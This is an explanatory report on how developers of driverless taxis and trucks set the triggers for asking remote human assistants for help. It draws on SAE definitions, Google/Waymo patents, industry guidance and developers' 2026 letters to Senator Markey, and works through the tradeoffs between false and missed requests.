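# When automated vehicles ask a person for help: how developers set the triggers and what the settings cost

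## What happens when a driverless vehicle asks for help

Driverless taxis and trucks carry nobody who could take over the driving, so the companies that operate them employ people in distant offices to help. When the driving software cannot resolve a situation, it sends those people a request over a wireless network.

In an ordinary case, a robotaxi reaches roadworks where cones in an unusual arrangement might shift the lane to one side or close it. *Fleet response*, which the American robotaxi company Waymo published in 2024, describes how the car may then ask a person to confirm which lane the cones close. The person sees live video from the car's outside cameras next to a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The person marks the closed lane but does not steer or brake the car. The software adds this answer to the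 information it already has, works out its own path past the cones and drives on.

The network causes little of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo gives no figure for the rest of the wait, which is presumably the time a person needs to become free, look at the scene and decide.

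Engineers must first decide how odd the cones have to look before the car asks for help. The trigger is the event or condition that sets off the request. When the trigger depends on a measured quantity, such as the software's confidence or the seconds spent standing still, the threshold is the value at which it fires. An over-sensitive threshold makes cars send needless questions and wait in traffic for the answers, while a lax one lets a car act on a wrong reading of the road without asking. Waymo gives no threshold values in either of its posts, which is normal in this industry.

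### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers, and J3016 describes systems without setting requirements for them. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. An ADS normally has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it was designed to work in, such as certain roads, weather and hours. One example in J3016 is a truck that runs only by day, between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away.

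When the trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The ADS may pull out of traffic, but J3016 also allows it to stop in its current path, so a car stopped in a live lane can be in a minimal risk condition.

J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle, in response to an event, so that the trip can continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". In one of its two examples, a vehicle cannot get round unannounced roadworks and a person supplies a new path. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a person looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere performs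 some or all of the driving task in real time, by steering, braking or accelerating. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee counted these two terms among the more important changes in the revised edition. They may change again, since the standards bodies list the technically equivalent international text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

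The boundary between assisting and driving is less obvious in practice than the definitions suggest, because a person can influence a vehicle's path quite closely without driving it. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides driving software into three stages. "Sense" builds a picture of the surroundings, "plan" chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and "act" turns the path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. If the person's input enters at the sense or plan stage, the ADS is still driving and the person is assisting. If it goes directly to the act stage, the person is driving. This distinction does not depend on the equipment the person uses. An assistant could turn a steering wheel to show that the car should go around a shadow on the road, and this would still count as assistance if the software used the movement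 only as a hint about what lay ahead.

The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports the company's position that its remote staff do not control, steer or drive the cars. It also reports that one group, the US-based Event Response Team, could move a stopped vehicle. Under Shi and colleagues' criterion, that is remote driving only if the team's command goes straight to the car's controls, and assistance if the team sends an instruction that the ADS carries out.

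A Level 3 system relies on a person in the driver's seat to take over the whole driving task when it asks, and under J3016 it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A driverless Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so it asks for information, and its safety is not supposed to depend on anyone answering.

### From a measured signal to a fallback

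A driverless vehicle measures a signal and asks for help when that signal crosses a threshold. The request is assigned to a remote assistant, who answers it, and the vehicle then runs its own check on the answer. If no answer comes, the vehicle uses a fallback.

The signal can arise in any part of the driving software. Shi and colleagues mention an object that the system cannot identify with certainty and a limit of the operational design domain. A blocked path or a long standstill could also produce the signal. Patents and industry guidance show how developers specify such conditions. Once the signal crosses its threshold, the vehicle sends a question along with sensor data. In Waymo's cones example, the vehicle asks a person to interpret the scene. May Mobility's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven developers in February 2026, describes assistants who suggest driving choices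 or approve ones the vehicle proposes, when those choices may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. If the ADS has already chosen an action and needs only approval, its question is a confirmation request.

A remote assistant then has to be free to respond. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for roughly 43 vehicles if the whole fleet were out at once. This ratio can work only if requests are short, fairly rare, and do not all arrive together.

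An assistant may answer with anything from one word to a drawn route. At Waymo, an assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. A March 2026 report from Senator Markey's office lists approvals and clarifications among the help that assistants provide, and treats the automated driving system as responsible for the driving.

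Developers put great weight on the next step, in which the vehicle checks the person's answer. Interiano (2026), writing for a driverless truck company in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that a truck acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". May Mobility's ADS can reject, adjust or delay an assistant's suggestion, and Waymo's can stop the car despite the advice. These are the companies' own descriptions of their designs, and none includes a count of how often the software has rejected a bad answer.

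In principle, the check should also be less reliable when the advice concerns something the ADS could not resolve itself. If an assistant proposes a path and the ADS detects a pedestrian on it, the ADS has independent grounds to refuse. But when the assistant advises that an object ahead is harmless, the ADS has asked because its own perception could not settle that question. To accept the answer, it has to set aside something it has detected. Shi and colleagues account for this in their framework. A person need not watch a vehicle that follows advice inside its operational design domain, but must watch it continuously when the advice leads it outside, because the system may then ignore an object it had detected and can no longer be relied on to avoid a collision.

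If nobody replies, the vehicle relies on its fallback. Aurora has set a safety requirement that an unanswered request should not affect the safety of the truck, which would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This works as long as the ADS is somewhere it can drive. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider a vehicle that asks for guidance because roadworks lie outside its operational design domain, then loses the connection halfway through them. The person can no longer guide it, and the ADS may not be able to bring it to a proper stop because nobody designed it for that place. They call this an undefined state. Simply braking may also be unsafe. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes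 in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, and they judged the manoeuvre unsafe on their assumptions. In J3016's own example, the roadworks are inside the operational design domain, so this difficulty does not arise.

The seven links do not always follow in the same order, and researchers disagree about where the stop belongs. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote assistance can help only a stationary vehicle, so the ADS must stop whenever it meets a difficulty on the move, which disrupts the traffic behind. They say a remote driver could take over while the vehicle is still rolling. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the argument favours its product. *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"*, by Baumann, Bengler and colleagues, describes an assistance case that begins from a minimal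 risk condition. Waymo's account does not make stopping a precondition, and in it the car keeps using new information while it waits. I see nothing in the definitions that would prevent a car from sending its question when it first sees the cones and getting the answer before it reaches them. But it would be asking with less information, and some of those questions would no longer need an answer by the time it got there.

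### Requests from the vehicle and interventions by a watcher

In the cases described so far, the vehicle starts the exchange, which Shi and colleagues call reactive assistance. In what they call proactive assistance, a person monitoring the vehicle notices a need that the ADS has not reported. Their example is an assistant who deactivates a vehicle because of a defect.

Reactive assistance depends on a trigger in the vehicle, whereas proactive assistance depends on a person watching, which is expensive. Waymo says that its assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles and respond only to requests from the ADS. German law, as Shi and colleagues describe it, does not generally require the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle to watch it continuously either. When nobody is watching, only the trigger can bring in a remote assistant, so no assistant will notice if the vehicle fails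 to ask for help.

### False requests and missed requests

J3016 reserves remote assistance for situations that the ADS cannot manage. Triggers can only detect these situations indirectly, through signs such as low confidence or a long wait, so a vehicle can request help it doesn't need or fail to request help it does need.

In a hypothetical version of the cone example, the software correctly reads the cones as closing the left lane and would have merged right. Its confidence falls just short of the threshold, so the car sends a request and slows down while a person confirms the reading. This is a false request, because the ADS would have acted correctly without help. On another street, the software misreads a similar row of cones as a shift of the lane. Its confidence is above the threshold, so the car drives into the closed section, where people are working. This is a missed request, because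 the ADS needed help and did not request it.

The empty bag example in J3016 fits neither category. The request looks like a false alarm because the bag was harmless, but the vehicle had stopped for it and moved on only because a person told it to. A request is false if the ADS would have coped without help, whether or not the scene turned out to be dangerous.

A false request also differs somewhat from a self-resolved one, which the ADS settles before anybody answers. Waymo writes that the car's surroundings can change while it waits, and that the "vast majority of such situations" end without assistance. This could mean that most requests resolve themselves, or only that most awkward situations do, whether or not the car sent a request. Waymo gives no figure for either. On the first reading, a large share of its requests would be unnecessary in hindsight. Some of them may still have been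 sensible when the car sent them, since nothing showed then that, for example, a delivery truck in the way would leave ten seconds later. An ADS can also settle a request wrongly, in which case the request was justified and the answer came too late.

Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the software assigns a confidence score to its reading of each set of cones and asks for help whenever the score is below the threshold. Correct readings tend to score higher than mistaken ones, but the scores overlap because software can read a strange layout correctly and a familiar-looking one wrongly. Raising the threshold therefore catches more mistakes but also prompts more needless requests, and lowering it does the reverse. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, and there is a formula for calculating it.

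A signal that better separates right readings from wrong ones reduces both errors at once, and so does an ADS that makes fewer mistakes. But when the software makes a mistake with complete confidence, no threshold will trigger a request except one that makes the car send a request at every cone.

Needless questions are also easier for a developer to find than questions the truck should have asked but didn't. Aurora records a session from the moment an assistant opens the tool and reviews the recordings to improve its product, so its engineers can study a needless question that reaches a person. If the truck never asks, there is no session to review. The developer presumably has to find the missed question by searching the driving logs, or learns of it from a complaint or a crash. A team that tunes its triggers mainly on recorded sessions will therefore see far more needless questions than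 missed ones.

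## How a trigger is written down: Google's patents and the industry's guidance

The most detailed public descriptions of triggers are in patents. Google obtained two of the fullest before its self-driving car project became Waymo. One describes how a car can detect that it is stuck, and the other describes how a car can ask for help when its software has low confidence. Both set out the quantities an engineer has to choose. They cannot show what Google's cars ran at the time or what a Waymo car runs today, because patent owners need not build their designs, and both patents offer many alternatives and present their numbers as examples.

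### A timer for a stuck car

*Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2015, US patent 8,996,224) begins with a simple trigger, a timer that starts whenever the car stops and raises an alert after N seconds. If N is 5, the car sends alerts at red lights, in stop-and-go freeway traffic and at busy stop signs, but if N is 600, it may wait at least ten minutes behind a double-parked car on an otherwise empty street. No single value works well because standing still is normal in some places and a sign of trouble in others. The patent's method therefore rules out the ordinary reasons for stopping and then sets the timer according to the reason that is left.

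1. The car checks its speed. If it is speeding up, or already moving faster than a threshold speed, it is not stuck. The claims cover thresholds from zero to 3 metres per second, which is about 11 km/h.
2. It checks for a traffic signal or sign that would explain the stop, such as a red light or a stop sign. If it has detected one, it is not stuck.
3. It checks whether it is waiting for its user, who may still be choosing a destination.
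4. If none of these applies, it identifies a cause, which may be another vehicle, a pedestrian or an object.
5. It starts a timer whose length depends on the cause. The example values are 8 seconds for a vehicle, 12 for an unknown object in the car's path and 18 for a pedestrian.
6. When the timer runs out, the car checks again. If the same cause is still holding it up, it sends the request. If that cause has gone, it may look for another.

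The timer is presumably longest for pedestrians because they usually move on by themselves. When a stopped vehicle and a pedestrian are both in the way, the car can run two timers, and either can trigger the request for help.

The timer can also depend on the place. In one version, if a car's lane is blocked where another blockage was reported in the last 15 minutes, the car reuses the earlier waiting time. On a street it has never driven before, it waits 12 seconds for a blockage in the kerbside lane and 15 seconds for one in any other lane. Herbach and Fairfield suggest also taking into account the day of the week, the hour, the amount of traffic and nearby buildings such as schools and stadiums. A company that did all this could not state its waiting time as one number.

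The second step prevents many false requests, but it can also stop a car from asking for help it needs. If someone has parked in front of the car at a stop sign, the car does not count as stuck because it has detected the sign. Herbach and Fairfield add a separate limit on how long a car may stand near a signal before it counts as stuck, but they give no number. Other gaps would depend on how an engineer wrote the code. At a busy crossing, for example, the software could treat each new pedestrian as a new cause and restart the timer every time, and the car might never ask. If it instead treated all pedestrians as one continuing cause, the car would ask after 18 seconds at every crowded crossing.

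The request contains the car's location and some basic sensor data. The assistance centre can accept or reject it, and can ask for more data. The car cannot transmit everything it records, so it may rank obstacles by their distance from itself or from its intended path. It sends video first where it can, because people understand video quickly. The remote assistant may then approve a path the car has proposed, change it or draw a new one. The new path can run through something the car's software has marked as an obstacle, if the assistant judges that the object does not block the way. An assistant can also lift a rule for a short stretch. In one of the patent's examples, a sign allows driving on the shoulder, and the assistant sends a path along the shoulder with a temporary exception to the car's rule against driving there. The car checks the path, asks for a final confirmation and can still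 reject the path if its sensors pick up something new.

That is a long exchange for one blocked lane, which helps explain why the inventors care so much about false alarms. They justify tuning the timer by citing staff costs and passengers' patience. These reasons make sense for a car that has already stopped, because a late request then mostly causes delay.

A stuck car doesn't have to ask a person for help first, either. *Managing Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles in Certain Situations* (2023), a US patent application, describes a second planning system that starts when the car is found to be stuck. If that system found a way out, the car would not need to send a request.

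### A score for an uncertain car

A car may still be moving when it is unsure of what it sees, and a missed request can then lead to a wrong manoeuvre. *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2016, US patent 9,465,388) describes a car that uses incoming sensor data to update its confidence that its current way of driving is correct. This confidence can be a probability. The car sends a request when it falls below a threshold, for which the patent gives no value.

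Several things can lower the score. The car may detect a possible pedestrian, or find that road markings and signs are not where its map shows them. Bushes may hide part of an intersection. A sensor may raise a warning, or two of the car's systems may disagree. A long standstill can also lower the score, which in the patent's example may begin to fall after one minute or five. The software can give more weight to factors that affect safety.

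Combining all of this into one score lets weak signs add up. A partly hidden view and a slightly doubtful object might each be tolerable alone but together justify asking for help. But one threshold then governs many different situations. If engineers lower it because the car asks too often about odd-looking objects, the car will also ask less often when it is unsure of its position. *Assisted perception for autonomous vehicles* (Fairfield, Furman and Herbach, 2015) instead applies the threshold to individual objects, having the car look for any whose detection confidence is too low. Researchers have also tried to learn from driving data when a car is about to fail, which would replace the hand-made score.

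The example numbers in the patents are weak evidence about real cars, as two patents that deal with standstills show. The same two inventors filed the stuck-car patent in March 2013 and the low-confidence patent in March 2014. In the earlier patent, a car asks for help after 8 seconds behind a stopped vehicle, while in the later one its confidence may only start to drop after 5 minutes. The designs are compatible, since one sends a request and the other lowers a score, but we can't tell from them how long a Google car actually waited.

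A low-confidence request contains the car's own model of its surroundings and, usually, live video, so that the assistant can compare the two. It may include time stamps so that the screen can show how old the picture is. In the version that the main claim covers, the request also contains several proposed ways to proceed. If a fallen tree lies across the lane, the car might offer to hold its position or to pass on the left. It can also ask first what the obstacle is and then what to do about it. If the car sends only one proposal and holds its position until someone approves, it is making a confirmation request.

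The assistant can answer in more ways than in the stuck-car patent. They may just identify an object and leave the rest to the car. They may also pick a manoeuvre, set a range of speeds or point to the part of the scene that matters, such as which of several police officers at an intersection the car should follow. Finally, they may set a level of caution, meaning how certain the car must be before it carries out a manoeuvre. This changes one of the car's own settings, and a car that has to be more certain throughout a construction zone could easily ask for help again a hundred metres further on.

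### Lists of situations

A developer can also name situations in advance and have the car ask for help whenever it recognises one. Waymo holds a patent on this approach, *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations* (Fairfield, Furman and Herbach, 2019). *Vehicle Remote Guidance System* (2024), a US patent application, gives a longer list of "predefined trigger events", including a school bus nearby, a group of pedestrians on the route, an obstacle in the way, a signal the car does not recognise and a person directing traffic against the normal rules.

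The same application adds a threshold for obstacles. The car works out a way around and, if the manoeuvre is simple enough, goes ahead without asking. If the manoeuvre's complexity is above a set level, or the car finds no practical way around, it slows down, stops and asks a person. For example, it would ask before using the oncoming lane to get past construction. The person may reply with two paths in order of preference, so that the car can take the second if the first is no longer open. The person may also tell the car to keep waiting, in which case the request has taken up their time and the car is still stopped.

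A list can catch some confident mistakes that a confidence threshold misses. The car asks for help when it sees a person directing traffic, even if it is sure that it has understood the gestures. But it must first recognise that somebody is directing traffic, so the list doesn't help if the car mistakes an officer for an ordinary pedestrian. Lists also produce false requests at a steady rate, because the car asks about easy cases as well as hard ones.

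### What the industry's guidance calls a trigger

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme that SAE's consortium arm set up in 2019, published a 25-page document on remote assistance, AVSC-I-04-2023, in November 2023. AVSC (2023) uses "triggers" to mean conditions that exceed what the ADS was designed to handle. When a trigger occurs, the ADS should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can request remote assistance. The process has three steps: the vehicle collects data, a trigger occurs, and the remote assistant responds with guidance, suggestions or recommendations.

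AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, explained one of the group's example triggers in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary painted lines lead traffic onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS sends its sensor data to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and replies that it is acceptable to proceed. The ADS then follows the lines around the construction.

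This example fits the definition rather awkwardly. The ADS has correctly identified the temporary lines and where they lead, but it lacks permission. The example can count as a trigger only if "design capabilities" include a developer's limits on what the ADS may do alone. The distinction matters for anyone counting requests, because frequent requests for permission don't mean that a vehicle often misreads the road.

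The definition also has a timing problem. Brettin and colleagues object to similar wording in J3016 because a situation that the ADS "cannot manage" could already involve unreasonable risk. If they are right, the trigger should occur while the ADS can still cope, which is roughly the purpose of a confidence threshold. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) allows both late and early requests. The ADS automatically sends a request if it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre while nobody is monitoring it. It may also ask a person to start monitoring it in complex or uncertain situations, before anything has gone wrong.

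Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help might be a concern for economies of scale but not for safety. He sees the danger in a vehicle that does not call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". That seems right for the vehicle and its passengers, but it leaves out the people behind them, since a car that stops in its lane to ask for help stays there until it gets an answer or finds its own way out.

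Companies can follow the AVSC document and still behave very differently. AVSC's best practices are voluntary, and all members must agree before one is published, according to SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024). Each developer decides how to implement them. One member's cars could wait ten times as long as another's before asking for help, and both companies could fairly claim to follow the guidance. A newer AVSC document (2026) covers the training and assessment of remote assistants.

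A separate international standard covers low-speed shuttles on predefined routes. According to the scope given in BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, it specifies the conditions under which remote functions need to be activated. ISO (2025) gives scenarios such as restarting from a bus bay, entering an intersection, passing an obstacle and meeting surroundings outside the operational design domain. If a shuttle asks for help at every bus bay, its operator can roughly estimate the number of requests by counting the bays, but requests that depend on where other people park are much harder to plan for.

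### Seven kinds of trigger

The table lists the main kinds of trigger and the setting an engineer can adjust in each. The last two columns contain hypothetical examples because the patents and guidance describe signals in much more detail than errors.

| Trigger | Signal | Adjustable setting | Typical false request | Typical missed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A score for an object, the car's position or its current way of driving | The score below which the car asks | A person in a bulky costume scores low, though the car would have given way anyway | The car misreads a familiar-looking scene and gives it a high score |
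| No progress for a set time | Low speed with no traffic signal to explain it | The speed limit, and the waiting time for each cause | A van drives off two seconds after the request | The car takes a parked van for the end of a queue at a red light |
| Limit of the operational design domain | Weather, road type, location or time of day | How close to the limit the car may come before it asks | Spray from a lorry looks like heavy rain | Fog thickens slowly and the car underestimates it |
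| Conflict with the map | Lane lines or signs in unexpected places | The size and number of mismatches the car tolerates | A road crew has repainted a line slightly to one side | A street has become one-way but its markings have not changed |
| Action that would break a traffic rule | A planned path that crosses a line or enters a forbidden area | Which rules need a person's approval | The car asks before following clearly marked temporary lines onto the shoulder | The car fails to notice a temporary no-entry sign, so its path seems legal |
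| Vehicle fault | A warning from a component, or systems that disagree | How serious the fault must be and how long it must last | Mud covers a camera for a moment | A camera slips out of alignment without raising a warning |
| Passenger's call | A button, an app or a spoken request | Which calls go to a remote assistant | A passenger presses the emergency button to change the destination | The passenger is asleep when the car takes a wrong turn into roadworks |

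The signals for low confidence, lack of progress, map conflicts and faults come from the patents, and the one for traffic rules comes from AVSC's construction example. In the traffic-rules row, the main setting is a policy about which rules the car may break without asking a person, which better perception won't settle. Where regulation requires a particular trigger, the developer has even less freedom.

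Faults and passengers' calls often involve staff who do other work besides answering the ADS. *Remote intervention* (2024), from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM), lists monitoring the vehicle's state and assisting passengers among its remote functions. AVSC recommends making the in-car control for an emergency stop noticeably different from the one for an ordinary change, such as a new route or an extra stop to pick up a friend. This should reduce mistaken calls.

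Unlike every other trigger in the table, a passenger's call does not depend on the car's software detecting a problem. A passenger who sees cones on both sides and workers ahead can call for help even while the ADS is operating with full confidence. Empty robotaxis and driverless trucks have no passenger to make that call.

### Persistence, cancellation and time-out

Besides the threshold, a developer has to choose how long a condition must last before the car asks for help, what cancels a request, and how long the car waits for an answer.

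The first of these settings is persistence. The timers of 8, 12 and 18 seconds in the stuck-car patent are persistence settings, and a confidence trigger can have one as well. Without it, a score that dipped for a tenth of a second while a lorry blocked the view would trigger a request. A stationary car, including one that stops before asking for help, can use a fairly long setting, but a moving car has much less time. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if it first detects odd cones 200 metres ahead, it has around 14 seconds before it reaches them. Two seconds of persistence leave 12 for a person to become free, look and reply, and rather less if the car is to brake gently.

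In Herbach and Fairfield's design, a car that has asked for help no longer counts as stuck once it picks up speed again. It then cancels its request and notifies the assistance centre. Without this rule, assistants would keep opening requests from cars that had already driven away.

A cancellation rule can also cancel requests too readily. Suppose the car moves up a few metres behind a van that is looking for a better place to unload. If a brief burst of speed is enough to cancel the request, the car has to restart its timer when it stops, and it may lose its place in the queue for an assistant. Engineers often avoid this repeated switching by using different values for switching on and switching off, which they call hysteresis. The car might ask for help after 8 seconds at a standstill but cancel the request only once it has driven 20 metres. It is also useful for developers to keep counting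 cancelled requests, because a rising number may be an early sign that a trigger has become too sensitive.

The situation can change while an answer is on its way. An assistant may approve a path into the oncoming lane from a picture several seconds old, just as the van begins to pull out. Herbach and Fairfield have the car check the positions of objects again before it moves. They add that if the delay is too long for the car to trust the answer, it may send another request, which is safer but doubles the work.

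The time-out is the longest the vehicle will wait for a reply. In the low-confidence patent, the request can include this limit to show the assistance centre how urgent it is. If the limit passes without a reply, a moving vehicle turns to its fallback. A longer time-out gives people more time to answer but leaves the vehicle in an uncertain situation for longer. If the time-out is shorter than the usual wait for a free assistant, most requests will end in the fallback.

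### A delivery van in the lane

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van on a two-way street. It can pass only by crossing the centre line, and its developer wants a person to approve that. This happens ten times, and the vans would drive off 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60, 90, 180, 600 and 1,200 seconds after the robotaxi arrives. Approval always comes 20 seconds after the request, and the oncoming lane is clear. The figures are invented, except for the shortest waiting time in the table, which is the patent's example value for a vehicle.

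| Waiting time before the request | Requests sent | Self-resolved | Answered by a person | Total time at a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 9 | 3 | 6 | 218 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 6 | 1 | 5 | 305 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 3 | 0 | 3 | 650 seconds |

With the 8-second setting, the car asks for help with every van except the one that leaves after 5 seconds. Three of its nine requests are false, because the van drives off before anyone answers and the car could simply have waited. A fourth request saves only two seconds. With the 120-second setting, the car asks only about the three vans that stay for 180 seconds or longer, so the assistants handle a third as many requests, but the car blocks the lane for three times as long.

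The same three vans account for 336 of the additional 432 seconds. The car asks for help with them under either setting, but it asks 112 seconds later each time under the longer one. The middle setting avoids much of this delay. Compared with the 8-second setting, it removes three requests and adds only 87 seconds of standing still across all ten stops.

The result depends on how long vans usually stay. On a street where drivers stop for half an hour to unload, the car might as well ask at once. Outside a school, where parents stop for ten seconds, it should wait. This supports using place-based timers, as in the stuck-car patent. Signals that distinguish one van from another, such as an open rear door or an empty driver's seat, would be even better, since they could reduce both false requests and delay.

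It also depends on the assistants keeping up with the requests. If a whole fleet used the 8-second setting and the extra requests raised the answering time from 20 seconds to 60, the total standstill would rise from 218 to 412 seconds. That is longer than with the 25-second setting and prompt answers, so past a certain point a more sensitive trigger makes the cars wait longer.

The time-out makes less difference in this example, because the car has already stopped. If no answer arrives in time, the car stays where it is unless it can reverse, turn around or pull over.

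If the van were instead standing just before a traffic light, the car would detect the light, take the van for the last vehicle in a queue and never start its timer. It would ask for help only on reaching the separate limit for cars standing near a signal, and shortening the ordinary waiting time from 120 seconds to 8 would not make it ask any sooner.

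## What seven developers told the US Senate in 2026

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate's commerce and transport committee, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, with Tesla last on 26 March. Their letters are the fullest public account of what developers say they actually run, whereas patents show what they could build. Waymo's reply came from its head of operations, and the other six came from lawyers or policy staff. None of the letters gives a threshold for when a vehicle asks for help.

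In question 1(c), the one most relevant to triggers, Markey asked how often remote assistance sessions take place, for example per vehicle-mile or per trip, and what proportion of them change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies withheld the rate, but they said more about what triggers a request for help and what the vehicle does next.

### When the vehicles ask, and what they do while they wait

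| Company | What makes the vehicle ask | Does it stop first? | Who proposes the plan? | If no answer comes or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A scene where human judgement would help, such as an unusual road closure | Unclear | The assistant offers information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | A driving choice that may fall outside pre-approved behaviour | Unclear | The vehicle or the assistant | Unclear, though the system blocks expired commands |
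| Motional | An unusual or ambiguous scene | Usually, or it moves very slowly | The vehicle, though the assistant may suggest another plan | The car stays stopped, or brings itself to a stop |
| Nuro | Uncertainty or an unusual situation | Unclear | Unclear; the assistant gives "limited, structured input" | The vehicle comes to a safe state if it loses all connection |
| Tesla | The ADS or a rider wants help | Unclear for advice, but yes for direct control | The assistant may advise or change the path | Unclear |
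| Waymo | An ambiguous scene where more context may help | Not necessarily | It varies; the assistant may suggest a path | The car often settles the question itself, and pulls over if it loses the connection |
| Zoox | The ADS needs more input | Unclear | The assistant sees what the vehicle intends and may suggest a path | The vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition alone, for example by pulling over |

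Motional describes the most cautious routine. In its letter's example, a car encounters unusual traffic controls at a passenger pick-up and drop-off point. The car recognises the situation, stops, and sends a request with the context and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area. Approving a plan presumably takes less time than drawing a path, but a busy assistant may approve a plausible plan without looking hard at the scene.

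When a Waymo car detects a collision, it alerts a person to confirm that one has happened, but it is supposed to pull over with or without the confirmation.

May Mobility's vehicles ask for help when they reach the limit of pre-approved behaviour, which the company sets itself. The request rate must therefore depend partly on how much the company has approved. If May Mobility allowed its vehicles to pass parked vans without asking, requests would drop immediately, even though the software would be no better at interpreting the road.

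Most of the companies describe a lost connection when they explain what happens without human help. But a car with a perfect connection may still wait if every assistant is busy. Aurora's safety requirement covers both cases, since Interiano applies it to a missing response "for whatever reason".

According to Zoox's letter, the company monitors how busy its assistants are and can activate more of them, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. No other company mentions limiting the number of cars to suit the number of assistants. Limiting cars is a sensible option because it reduces the number of requests for help without making any car's triggers less sensitive.

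Tesla gives its assistants the widest powers. They can change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 mph, which Tesla says avoids waiting for someone to come and move a car stuck in a bad position. Waymo's Event Response Team has a much narrower tool, which can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

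Every company also told Markey that its software would refuse dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions this claim because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

Several companies gave Markey's staff figures for network delay, which averaged between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds one way. May Mobility put its worst case at 500 milliseconds, which the report suggests may be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. A delay of half a second would be a serious problem for remote driving, but it hardly matters to a vehicle that may wait much longer for a free assistant. Markey had also asked how long a person takes to begin dealing with a request. Waymo came closest to answering, saying that its assistants deliver advice an average of "a matter of seconds" after the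 request, but it gave no worst case.

### Questions that Waymo's cars answer themselves

Waymo says in its letter that its cars ask a person for help when more context may be useful, even if the car "can confidently proceed". The company presents this as a safety redundancy.

Many of these must be false requests, because a confident car is usually right. They may still be worth sending, since asking about certain scenes regardless of confidence can catch some mistakes that a confidence threshold misses. Waymo does not explain which scenes these are. The answer can also only prevent a mistake if it arrives before the car has driven on.

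In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant provides an answer, which the company's 2024 post had left ambiguous. Waymo gives no percentage, and elsewhere in the letter it uses the weaker phrases "most of the time" and "a significant portion".

Since answers take seconds on average, most self-resolved requests presumably end within seconds too. If so, a slightly longer persistence setting would prevent many of them. In a hypothetical case, a car sends 100 requests and resolves 80 of them itself within five seconds. If it waited five seconds before asking, it would send only 20 requests, but each answer would arrive five seconds later.

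That tradeoff is good for a stopped car, but it may not be for one still moving towards the problem. A developer with enough staff could reasonably accept many withdrawn requests to get the few that matter. However, assistants spend time opening requests that are withdrawn while they are reading them, and Waymo has not said how much.

Waymo also does not say whether the car resolves its questions correctly. "Resolved" could mean only that the software became confident enough to continue. To find out, Waymo would have to compare what the car did with what an assistant would have advised, which it could do from its logs.

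### Motional's fall from 90% to 6%

In the letters, only Motional gave figures on what the requests were about. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car get past an unusual static obstacle. By March 2026, that share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

This is a share, so we cannot tell from it whether the cars ask for help more or less often than they used to. If 90 of 100 interactions in 2022 concerned static obstacles, that share could drop to 6% with the total either falling or rising. If the other 10 interactions stayed constant, obstacle cases would have to fall to fewer than one, and the total would drop to about 11. If the 90 obstacle cases stayed constant, the others would have to grow to 1,410, and the total would rise to 1,500.

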